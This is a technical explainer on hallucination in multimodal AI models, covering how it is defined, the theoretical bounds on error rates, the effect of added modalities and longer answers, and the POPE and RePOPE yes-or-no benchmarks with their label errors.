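# Hallucination in Multimodal Models: Whether More Kinds of Input and Output Make It Worse, and How It Is Measured

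## What hallucination means in a multimodal model, and what is being widened

A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one modality, or kind of input or output (text, image, video or audio). Most of today's multimodal models are built around a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word-piece after another. They have inherited its best-known fault, hallucination, which means producing fluent, specific statements that nothing in their input supports. A common worry is that hallucination gets worse as models take in and produce more kinds of material. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as a hallucination and on what exactly has been expanded.

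Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* A blue car and a woman walking a dog are on screen, all silent, and the only sound is the siren of an ambulance out of view. Asked to "describe what you see and hear", the model reports a car engine and a barking dog but leaves out the siren. The scene is a drawn illustration, not a logged test item, but Selvakumar and colleagues went on to measure the pattern it represents in real clips with swapped soundtracks.

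### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination is output that contradicts the model's input or is not supported by it, so the invention in the model's answer is a hallucination, but the omission of the siren is not. For video with sound, where the input is visual material V, audio A and text T, *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as information in the answer Y that neither V nor A supports. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions missing objects as a way to get a picture wrong but sets them aside because human judges mind a false statement more than a gap. Since omissions don't count as hallucinations, a model can lower its hallucination rate simply by writing less, so a fair test needs a separate measure of what the model missed.

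Some neighbouring errors are easy to confuse with hallucination, and the siren scene can illustrate them. Suppose the model identifies the siren correctly and adds that Americans call an ambulance by dialling 999. That is a factual error: it is false about the world, and no frame or second of sound bears on it. Suppose instead that the model takes the siren for a car alarm. That is a misperception, because the sound was there and the model misread it. Or suppose it reports, correctly, that the siren is growing louder, and concludes that the ambulance is driving away. Here the perception is right and the inference wrong. (A model that describes a picture nobody gave it makes yet another mistake, the "mirage", which needs its own tests.)

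The factual error falls outside the definition. Misperception and bad inference are harder to exclude, since "car alarm" and "driving away" are also statements that the clip contradicts. "Hallucination" describes an output, while "misperception" and "bad inference" describe how an output came about, so a test that looks only at answers will usually count both as hallucination. Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, do the same. One of their examples is a red and white sign that a model describes as a "red and white Chinese character", which looks like misreading. This matters for any claim about widening, because a model that registers sound badly and a model that registers it well but doesn't use it can get the same score, even though they need different fixes.

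The field uses the term more loosely than the definition. Bai and colleagues adopt a distinction from text-only research between factuality (whether the output matches the world) and faithfulness (whether it matches the instructions and the input), and note that multimodal work is mainly about mismatch with the visual input. But *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) uses "hallucination" for both wrong facts and contradictions of the image. Sahoo, Meharia and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination in Large Language, Image, Video and Audio*, list factual inaccuracy as one of four types of hallucination. Wang (2024), in *LightHouse*, goes further and defines hallucination as output that fails to match the current reality of the world, which would make every factual error a hallucination. Two papers that report a "hallucination rate" may therefore have counted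 different things.

A narrower term, cross-modal hallucination, has become common for models that take in sound as well as pictures. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where one modality improperly influences what a model predicts about another. The invented engine fits this definition if the picture of a car led the model to report the sound. A wrong answer alone does not reveal its cause, however, so it cannot show that the term applies. The model might instead have reported an engine because street scenes in its training text usually have traffic noise.

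What the false statement is about gives a more practical way of sorting. Bai and colleagues distinguish three types for still pictures:

- An object hallucination names something that is absent. In their example a caption mentions benches, a fence and clouds that the photograph does not contain.
- An attribute hallucination gets a property of a real object wrong, as when the caption has "pink blossoms" and the blossoms are another colour.
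- A relation hallucination has the right people and things in the wrong arrangement. The caption puts people "standing around her, watching" when they are doing no such thing.

Video and sound need a fourth type, the event. In Wang's example, a caption says a woman is drawing on a sheet of paper when she is folding it. Bai and colleagues classify actions and events as attributes, which works for photographs but less well for sound, because a bark or a siren is itself an event and may have no visible object to attach to. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses separate test questions for objects and events. In the siren scene, the two invented details, the engine and the barking, are events attached to a real car and a real dog, so a checker that only listed objects would pass the answer.

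### How pictures and sounds become words

Most of these models consist of encoders, adapters and a language model, which Guo and colleagues call the perceptual, cross-modal and response modules. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a sound into vectors (long lists of numbers). The vision encoder, usually a Vision Transformer, cuts each frame into small patches, records each patch's position and computes a vector for it. The audio encoder cuts up a spectrogram in the same way, which is a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Developers normally train the encoders beforehand, separately from the language model.

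A language model takes vectors that represent pieces of text, so the adapter must first convert these vectors into a form it can use. In many models the adapter is a small learned projection, either one matrix or a shallow network. Another design, the Q-Former, uses a set of learned query vectors to extract information from the encoder's output. Either way, the resulting vectors for pictures and sound have the same length as those for words, so the model can process them all in one sequence. Omni-modal models take text, images, video and audio, and some also produce several of them. *CAD* (2026) describes how recent ones, such as Qwen2.5-Omni, interleave sound and picture along a shared timeline, so that the siren at second three sits next to the frames from the same second.

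The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers, in which each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but not on later ones. At the end it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Leng and colleagues write one such step as

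yₜ ~ p(yₜ | v, a, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at step t, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already written. The visual input is v, the audio is a, and the text, including the user's question, is x. The letter p is the probability distribution that the trained model computes over possible next tokens, the bar means "given", and the ~ means that the model draws the token from that distribution. Suppose the model has written "I can hear a dog". The soundtrack a should determine how probable "barking" is as the next word, and in the siren scene a contains no barking. But v contains a dog, and the words already written make "barking" a very likely continuation in ordinary English.

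The formula Leng and colleagues wrote down would still describe a model whose probabilities did not depend on the audio, a. They give examples of models relying too heavily on language, on vision and on audio. One video shows finger skateboarding, with tiny shoes on someone's fingers. Asked "Did you see shoes worn on feet?", models answer yes because of the language prior, which is what the model expects from text alone. Another video shows a hammer while the soundtrack has only speech and birdsong, and models report the sound of hammering. In a third, thunder is audible over a village under dark clouds, and models report lightning that the video does not show. Relying on one modality for a question that should be answered from another is called modality dominance.

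The way developers train the parts makes this possible. Bai and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, developers train only the adapter, using pairs of images and captions, and keep the encoder and the language model frozen. In the second, they train the model on instructions and answers. Chen and colleagues add that most omni-modal training matches video with text and sound with text separately, without teaching the model how a video relates to its soundtrack.

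Some models also produce images, video or speech. Chen and colleagues note that these models attach another component to the language model, such as a diffusion block, which builds a picture by removing noise step by step. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call a model that accepts and generates any modality an "all-modality" or "any-to-any" model.

### Who says that widening makes it worse

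Leng and colleagues come close to stating the claim outright. They write in their introduction, much less boldly than in their title, that accommodating audio and video makes it harder to align and fuse the inputs, "which may lead to increased hallucinations". They cite earlier work for the difficulty of alignment and fusion, but they hedge the link to hallucination with "may" and give no figure for it.

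Other papers make even weaker claims. Chen and colleagues say that fully multimodal settings "introduce new challenges", and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, say that the complexity of cross-modal interaction makes the challenges "unique". New or unique challenges do not necessarily mean more errors. Wang says that hallucinations from several modalities can influence each other, but not in which direction. *CAD* warns of harmful conflicts in fusion, but only when the signals are inconsistent. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026) states that broader coverage of modalities "does not necessarily ensure reliable evidence integration", which denies a guarantee of improvement without claiming harm. Sahoo and colleagues report that hallucination also occurs in vision, audio and video models, but this does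 not show where it is worse.

Work on alignment is a second source for the claim, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. "Alignment" can mean matching the internal representation of a picture with that of the words for it. *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023), an early survey, uses it this way when it says that alignment "can be even more challenging" for heterogeneous modalities. "Alignment" can also mean training a model to do what people want, which is the sense Ji and colleagues use when they call it a pressing challenge as the number of modalities grows.

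Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of model outputs for each of eight tasks and measured how often the annotators agreed on the better one. Agreement was 73.2% for text answers to text prompts, 62.5% for text answers about an image, 63.2% for images generated from text, and 58.7% for audio generated from text. Such disagreement could well make training on human preferences noisier, but the agreement rates measure human judgement about quality, not hallucination. Agreement also does not fall neatly with the number of modalities, since it differed between generating images and generating audio from text, which both involve two. The margins are roughly five to eight points on every task beyond plain text, so the only gap that stands out is between text alone and everything else.

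At least one early observation suggests the opposite. *Beyond Task Performance* (2023) reports that pretraining on more multimodal data seemed to reduce object hallucination, since every second-generation model of the open vision-language model OpenFlamingo did better than the first generation. But the additional data was of the same kinds as before, and the two generations may differ in other ways too.

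### Three kinds of widening, and what would test each

These papers mostly leave open what is being widened. The change could be an extra input for a question the model could already answer, new kinds of question, or outputs that are longer or in another modality. A model could get worse under one of these changes and better under another.

Wang describes a factual question whose answer is Joseph Robinette Biden Jr., put to a model together with an image containing the name "Barack Hussein Obama II". The model gives the name in the image. In another of Wang's cases, a model is asked whether badminton rackets usually go with shuttlecocks, is shown a picture of a racket beside a basketball, and says no. Both answers are, strictly speaking, factual errors, but they show how an unnecessary input can lead a model to a wrong answer.

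In this sense, the claim is confirmed if the same model, on the same questions, makes more unsupported statements with the extra input than without it, and refuted if the rate is equal or lower. *Bridging Ears and Eyes* (2025) uses much of this design. It asks the same ten-option question about what is making a sound, with the audio alone, a silent video, or a video with its sound. But it scores wrong choices, which are not always hallucinations, and some of its models take only one kind of input, so part of the comparison is between different models. The choice of clips matters as much as the design. Selvakumar and colleagues point out that sound and picture mostly agree in natural video, and that scenes where every sound comes from off screen are rare. A test made up of mismatched clips measures what happens when inputs conflict, so it would overstate the harm that an added soundtrack does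 in ordinary use and might hide a benefit.

A model that gains audio input can be asked what it heard, so it can hallucinate about sounds as well as pictures. That increase is trivial, and the claim that more kinds of input and output make hallucination worse is only interesting when it is about rates. If models invent sounds more often than they invent objects, on questions of matched difficulty, then they are worse at interpreting sound than pictures, perhaps because they had too little audio training data. That would be worth knowing, but it would not show that adding audio did any damage. Adding audio does damage if the model gets worse at describing silent pictures after its developers train it to process sound. If its scores on the old questions hold steady or rise, the stronger form of the claim fails, however poorly the model interprets sound.

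How much hallucination appears to increase with output length depends largely on whether one counts answers or claims. If each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and an answer with fifty has a 64% chance. The response-level rate, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, is about six times as high for the longer answers, but the claim-level rate, the share of all claims that are unsupported, is still 2%. To show that long outputs make a model less reliable, a study would have to find that the claim-level rate rises with length. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this counting problem with wordy models such as Gemini, whose long answers gave its detectors more to flag, and recommends checking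 claim by claim.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) gives some reason to expect that. It compared eight models trained to reason at length before answering with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, and found more hallucination in all eight across five benchmarks. But the reasoning models had also received additional training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of writing more from that of the training.

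Hallucination is harder to define when the output isn't text. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,000 samples in which human annotators judged individual claims, covering text about images, video and audio as well as images, video and audio generated from text. When a model generates a picture from text, the prompt is the input. A prompt for a dog in a park does not mention the sky, the grass or the dog's collar, yet a picture has to put something in those places. If every unsupported detail counted as a hallucination, every generated picture would be full of them, so the test has to be contradiction, and *OmniHallu* does define hallucination as output that contradicts or misrepresents its input. A hallucination rate for captions is therefore not comparable with one for generated pictures, and a gap between them would not show whether adding kinds of input or output makes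 hallucination worse. Speech is easier to compare with text, because one can ask the same model the same question about the same clip, take one answer in writing and one aloud, and check both transcripts against the clip.

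## Why more kinds of input and output could raise or lower error in theory

In theory, adding more kinds of input and output to a model can raise or lower its error rate. An ideal learner could use the information in an extra input, or ignore it without doing worse. But real models learn from limited data, often write long answers, and are scored on tests that reward guessing, all of which can raise error. Researchers have proved parts of this, mostly for text.

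### An ideal predictor can ignore an extra input

Take a question with one right answer, Y, such as whether the dog in a video is barking. A predictor that gets only the picture, V, is a rule f that turns V into an answer. The best such rule has the lowest possible chance of being wrong:

e(V) = min Pr[f(V) ≠ Y], over all rules f

Now add the soundtrack, A, and let the rules use both. Every rule that uses V alone is still available, because a rule for V and A may simply leave A out. The minimum now covers a larger set of rules, so it cannot be higher:

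e(V, A) ≤ e(V)

The best possible error actually falls if, for some clips, hearing the sound changes which answer is more probable.

An example from text shows how a missing input can cause errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers the trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind", but a trigram model sees only "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that also takes in the first word can get both right. Similarly, a model that is asked about sound but given a silent video is missing information it needs.

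The inequality applies to the best possible rule, but training uses finite data and a finite number of parameters, so it may not find that rule. If a model gets worse at an old question after gaining an input, and the mix of clips is the same as in training, the cause must be what it learned. One possible cause is a shortage of memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat memorising patternless facts as a membership test, in which a learner must decide whether a plausible claim is one of the facts it stored. They prove that when memory is limited and true facts are rare among plausible claims, the most efficient strategy is to give some false claims high confidence rather than abstain or forget, even with perfect data and optimal training. If a model of fixed size must also store facts about sounds, it has less memory for each fact, which should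 increase false confidence. But a larger model could make up the shortage, and the theorem applies more directly to names and dates than to what is visible in a picture.

The inequality also holds only on average, over one mix of clips. Suppose that in ordinary footage 90% of the dogs on screen are barking. In one clip the soundtrack is muffled, and the sound is four times as likely if the dog is silent as if it is barking. The odds of barking are 9 to 1 from the picture alone and 9 to 4 after weighing the sound, which is a probability of 69%. An ideal predictor answers "barking", which is usually right in ordinary footage. The same answer is always wrong on a test made only of clips with the bark removed. Even an ideal predictor can therefore fail on mismatched clips if it learned from ordinary ones. Kalai and colleagues list this gap between training and test data, known as distribution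 shift, among the general causes of error.

### Combinations outgrow the data

Kalai and colleagues note that a model needs exponentially more data to predict from more preceding words, because the number of possible contexts multiplies. Adding kinds of input multiplies the possible combinations in the same way. With 100 objects and 100 sounds, there are 200 things to recognise but 10,000 possible pairs. With a third input that has 100 possible values, there are a million possible triples.

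A million clips would still supply 100 examples of each pair if all pairs were equally common. In natural video, however, sound and picture usually match. If each object has one usual sound and these 100 matching pairs make up 99% of the clips, only 10,000 clips remain for the other 9,900 pairs, an average of about one each. If those clips are spread randomly among the pairs, roughly 3,600 pairs never appear, and about as many appear exactly once.

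Whether these gaps matter depends on what the model has learned. A model that recognises barking from the sound alone needs good examples of 100 sounds, and it can identify a bark over a picture of a piano even if that pair never appeared in training. Another model may have learned to report barking whenever a dog is on screen. This is a spurious correlation, a link learned because two things often appear together and then applied when only one is present. In the skewed dataset above, the shortcut is right 99% of the time, so training does little to correct it. The coverage argument therefore assumes that models learn combinations and not just their parts, which counting combinations cannot establish. Yes-or-no tests on objects and sounds that usually go together can measure how far this is true.

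### The theorems on rare facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the best-known mathematical result about rarely seen facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example is a sentence about where and on which day someone named Alexa Wilkins had a sandwich for lunch. The person, the sandwich and the restaurant may each appear often in the training data, while the combination appears only once. They call such a fact arbitrary because no rule lets a learner work it out from other facts. Whether 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, which a learner can get right without having seen it. They find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts.

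Their setting is deliberately easy for the model. It trains on n documents, drawn independently, with at most one fact in each and no falsehoods. They then assume that:

- False statements far outnumber true ones. If F is the set of facts and H the set of possible hallucinations, |F| ≤ e^(−s)|H| for some large s.
- The facts are regular. Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in real text.

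Under these assumptions, for any training algorithm and with probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. Mis is the model's miscalibration. A model is calibrated if statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in real text. The last two terms are small when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large.

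Alan Turing estimated the probability that the next observation will be something new as roughly the share of past observations that occurred only once. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements a total probability of about that share. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't tell which are true, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, about half of what the model generates about lunches will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala construct an algorithm that is nearly calibrated and hallucinates at no more than about this rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum rate in general.

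The bound depends heavily on the regularity assumption. Without the second half of that assumption, the third term grows in proportion to n, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound then becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

Kalai and Vempala also prove a corollary that applies more directly to adding kinds of input and output than their main result does. It extends the bound to k types of fact, each with its own MF and miscalibration. k appears only in the last two terms, where it loosens the bound slightly. By this theory, a model that starts to learn a new type of arbitrary fact gains a new lower bound on its hallucination rate for that type, while the bounds for the old types stay roughly the same.

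Kalai and colleagues later brought in prompts and the answer "I don't know". In their version, each prompt c has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and a set E_c of wrong ones. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer among the N training examples, divided by N. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

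err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, N is a billion and the model is calibrated, the floor is about 19%, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one.

### Generating an answer and judging one

That floor rests on a more general theorem, which links writing answers to judging them. Kalai and colleagues set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are wrong responses picked uniformly at random. The model itself serves as the judge. It counts as accepting a response if it would write that response with a probability above 1/min|E_c|. If err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges and V_c is the set of valid responses to prompt c, then for any error-free training distribution and any base model (one fresh from its first stage of training),

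err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the acceptance threshold and the share of the training data that does. The factor of 2 arises because wrong responses make up only half of the test. Suppose every prompt has 100 wrong responses and the model accepts 20 of them. It produces each of those 20 with a probability above 1%, so it produces one of them more than 20% of the time. In the test, the same 20 mistakes count as a misjudgement rate of only 10%.

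If the prompt is a clip with a question, the theorem suggests when a wider input would do harm. With one valid answer and 100 wrong ones per question, a calibrated model that misjudges 10% of items must give wrong answers at least 19% of the time. So a model that is worse at judging claims about sounds than claims about objects has a higher floor for sounds. For yes-or-no questions the bound is empty, because there is one wrong answer for each valid one and the second term equals 1. Kalai and colleagues cover that case separately. When every prompt has exactly one correct response, abstaining is not an option, and C is the smallest number of choices,

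err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

where opt(G) is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model in the family G could reach. For trigram models and the "out of" sentences, C is 2 and opt(G) is one half, which gives the error rate of at least 50%.

### Whether the theorems reach images and sound

Kalai and colleagues note that the distribution a model learns may include multimodal inputs, but they give no worked example with a picture or a sound. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites the lower bound in a single list of causes for language and multimodal models, but does not extend the proof.

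Kalai and Vempala prove their lower bound on the error rate only for factual errors. For errors about a source document, they see "no clear statistical argument" that mistakes must occur, because anyone who can check the output against the source can filter them out. A caption that contradicts its picture is this kind of error, so their bound does not show that a model must invent a sound such as a bark. Filtering does require a reliable checker, though, and a paragraph of text is easier to check than a muffled soundtrack. Where checking fails, the Is-It-Valid theorem is the relevant one.

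Pairs of objects and sounds also fit the assumptions badly. Regularity requires all unseen combinations to be equally likely, but a dog is much more likely to be paired with a growl than with the sound of a piano. Links between appearances and names probably fit best. Yang and colleagues mention that models fail to recognise new devices and company logos that are absent from their training data, and no rule connects a logo's appearance to its company. A model that takes in pictures must learn many such links, and a model that takes in sound must also learn which voice belongs to which person.

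The floor also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system never hallucinates if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know". It avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated. Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it, and GPT-4's measured calibration was worse after that stage. Kalai and Vempala add that documents containing several facts might make models hallucinate less, in which case their bounds would not hold. A video with its soundtrack is one such document.

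### Longer answers leave more room for error

Models that take in more can usually say more, and a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error even if the claim-level rate stays the same. For m independent claims, each unsupported with probability q, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)^m. At q = 5%, it rises from 18.5% for four claims to 64% for twenty. Kalai and colleagues fit open-ended writing into their framework by counting a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error, so for such writing the error rate in their theorems also rises with length, even if the claim-level rate does not. They add that it would be natural to consider degrees of error.

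In practice, errors in different claims are not independent, and the dependence can work in opposite ways. An early mistake can lead to later ones, because each new word depends on the words already written. If a model wrongly writes that a dog is barking, it may go on to describe the owner hushing it. The chance of error might then be 5% per claim until the first mistake and 20% per claim afterwards. Alternatively, errors may cluster in difficult clips. For example, one clip in ten might have errors in half its claims, while the other nine have none.

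| Assumption | Response-level rate, 4 claims | Response-level rate, 20 claims | Claim-level rate, 4 claims | Claim-level rate, 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18.5% | 64% | 5% | 5% |
| An early error breeds later ones | 18.5% | 64% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Errors cluster in difficult clips | 9.4% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The response-level rate depends only on whether an answer contains any mistake, so it is the same in the first two rows. Only the claim-level rate shows the compounding. In the third row, longer answers barely change either rate.

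Researchers disagree about whether errors inevitably compound in models that write one token at a time. Yang and colleagues describe compounding as a weakness of such models and cite work in which quality falls rapidly with length, though that work assumes a constant error rate per token. Kalai and Vempala argue that any probability distribution over whole documents can also be expressed one token at a time, so the format by itself causes no errors. They allow that limits on computation might make a model start a sentence it cannot truthfully finish. If they are right, compounding results from imperfections in models, as does any rise in error under the ideal-predictor argument, and its size has to be measured by comparing claims early and late in an answer.

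Alansari and Luqman (2025) report in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that text models hallucinate less often when they choose from a few fixed options than when they write freely. This fits the idea that richer outputs bring more errors, but the two kinds of task differ in many ways besides output length.

### Tests that give no credit for "I cannot tell"

Kalai and colleagues also trace confident errors to the way developers grade models. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial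 credit. A yes-or-no question about whether a sound is present also rewards guessing if graders mark "I cannot tell" as wrong.

The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker. It is a further assumption that training pushes models towards this strategy, though a plausible one, since developers compete on these scores. The incentive to guess is also the same however many modalities a model has. It would make a model with more modalities hallucinate more only if adding them left the model uncertain more often, and an extra input can reduce uncertainty by supplying missing information. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about web search, which is also an extra source of information. Studies find that search reduces hallucination, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search results are inconclusive.

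As a remedy, they propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If a correct answer scores one point and the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.9, for instance, the penalty for a mistake is nine points.

When abstaining is allowed, an extra input still can't lower an ideal predictor's best possible score, but it can increase the number of false statements by making the predictor confident enough to answer. Suppose t is 0.9 and an ideal predictor is only 50% sure of each answer from the picture alone. It always abstains, so it never hallucinates. If adding the sound makes it 95% sure, it answers every question and gets 5% of them wrong. Its average score rises from 0 to 0.5, but its hallucination rate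 also rises, from zero to 5%. A fair comparison before and after adding an input therefore has to count refusals as well as errors.

### A theory built for multimodal models

In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Sarkar and Das (2025) give a formal treatment of hallucination in multimodal models. They define a region K of plausible outputs within the space of all possible outputs, and a smaller region of verifiably true outputs within K. An output counts as a hallucination only if it falls outside K. This definition is awkward for studying whether adding kinds of input and output raises or lowers error, because K includes completions that suit the context even if nobody can verify them, and barking from a visible dog seems to be one. Sarkar and Das say explicitly that plausible but ungrounded outputs are not hallucinations, so their measure could miss an invented bark entirely.

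They next give each output an energy, a number that reflects how badly it fits the prompt. Encoders represent the output and the prompt as vectors in each modality. The energy combines the mismatches within each modality, between pairs of modalities and across all of them jointly. An output's probability is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), a formula from physics, so outputs with lower energy are more probable. The hallucination energy of an output outside K is how far its energy exceeds a baseline for K.

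To put limits on that quantity, Sarkar and Das build a graph whose nodes are units of meaning and whose links join similar ones. They describe its connections with a matrix called the Laplacian, and use the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how tightly the graph holds together) to derive, for outputs outside K,

m·e^(−2τλ_max)·‖c‖² ≤ hallucination energy ≤ M·e^(−2τλ₂)·‖c‖²

Here c is the contrast between the output and the plausible region, and τ sets how far similarity spreads through the graph. The second-smallest and largest eigenvalues are λ₂ and λ_max, and m and M are positive quantities that may change over time.

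The derivation assumes the physical formula for probabilities, the split of the energy into separate terms, and encoder vectors that stay within fixed limits. A third modality adds terms to the energy, but the terms for pairs can be negative and the theory does not set their weights, so it does not imply that hallucination rises with the number of modalities. Sarkar and Das also impose the floor from Kalai and Vempala rather than deriving it. They estimate the probability of unseen outputs, multiply it by a constant of at most 1, and choose τ so that their lower bound stays at or above the result.

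Their experiments use two datasets of images with text and one of audio with text, together with three combinations of ready-made encoders and language components. Their score averages 0.83 at separating hallucinated from non-hallucinated outputs, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of three simple confidence measures averages 0.80. In both model combinations that ran on all three datasets, the median hallucination energy was highest for audio, at 2.35 against 2.11 for image captions in one and 2.08 against 1.92 in the other. The datasets differ in content as well as in modality, so these gaps do not establish that audio is harder. The main experiments also do not test whether adding modalities makes hallucination worse, because they do not compare the same model on the same items with a modality added or removed.

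## Yes-or-no tests of what a model saw and heard

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a spurious correlation by showing it one half of a familiar pair and asking about the other. For example, they might show it a photograph of a dining table with no chairs and ask whether there is a chair. The answers are easy to score because they are just yes or no, and the same kind of question works for sounds. Leng and colleagues use a test of this kind to argue that audio makes hallucination worse.

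### Questions about absent objects

The best-known test is POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They start with 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. About each photograph they ask six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three concern objects that the annotators marked, so the right answer is yes. The other three concern objects that the annotators did not mark, so the right answer is no. Li and colleagues choose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test:

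- In the random version, they pick any three objects that the photograph lacks.
- In the popular version, they pick the three most common objects in the whole dataset that the photograph lacks.
- In the adversarial version, they pick the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

Every version has 3,000 questions and uses the same photographs and "yes" questions. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger edition that adds two image datasets and has 27,000 questions in total.

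Li and colleagues included common objects and objects that often appear together because models had often invented such objects in captions. Across four models, roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. When a photograph contained a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables.

The three versions differ only in their absent objects, so comparing them isolates the effect of familiarity. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, correctly answered yes to 93% to 94% of the questions about present objects in each version (its perception accuracy). Its hallucination resistance, the share of questions about absent objects that it answered with no, can be calculated from the published accuracy. It was 84% for random objects, 69% for popular ones and 55% for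 those that usually accompany what is in the picture. This is good evidence that models learn combinations as well as their parts, which the argument about coverage of the training data depends on.

Three of the other models answered yes to nearly everything. MultiModal-GPT answered yes every time in the popular and adversarial versions, which gave it an accuracy of 50%. Yet its F1 score, POPE's main measure, was 66.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (here the same as perception accuracy), which were 50% and 100% for this model. Tossing a coin for each answer gives an F1 of only 50%, so F1 favors models that habitually answer yes over ones that guess at random.

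This also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for POPE, that its results change little when the questions are reworded. They asked the model LLaVA the same questions in four wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. When they reworded a request for a caption, the share of invented objects ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. But LLaVA answered yes to about 95% of POPE's questions even in the random version, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7% under any wording. The small spread may reflect LLaVA's tendency to answer yes more than the stability of the test.

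A balanced score avoids the problem by averaging perception accuracy and hallucination resistance. A model that ignores the picture and answers yes with probability q has a perception accuracy of q and a hallucination resistance of 1 − q, so its average is 50% whatever q is. When a test has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the balanced score equals ordinary accuracy.

Yes-or-no questions also name objects that the model might never have mentioned unprompted, and no scoring method removes this limit. Li and colleagues compared the answers with captions by the same models. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. A "no" is therefore a good sign that the model won't invent the object unprompted, but a "yes" is harder to interpret because InstructBLIP's captions averaged about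 eight words and had room for only a few of the objects it would have confirmed.

### Faulty labels in POPE

POPE takes its correct answers from the MSCOCO annotations. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or unclear. Of the questions labelled yes, 9.3% were labelled wrongly and 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli and a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. Of the questions labelled no, 1.7% were labelled wrongly, often because the annotators had missed a person in the background or behind glass, and 4.3% were ambiguous, for example because a teddy bear may or may not count as a bear.

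The error rates vary more than these averages suggest. The label was wrong for 0.3% of the "no" questions in the random version and 2.2% in the adversarial version, where another 7.3% were ambiguous. An object that often appears with the others in a picture is more likely to be present but unlabeled. This accounts for some of the extra "hallucination" in the adversarial version, but far too little to explain InstructBLIP's 28-point drop.

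Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 newer models. On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most of them. InternVL2.5-26B's count, for example, rose from 60 to 111. Many models had made the same mistakes as the annotators, and the original labels had counted those answers as correct.

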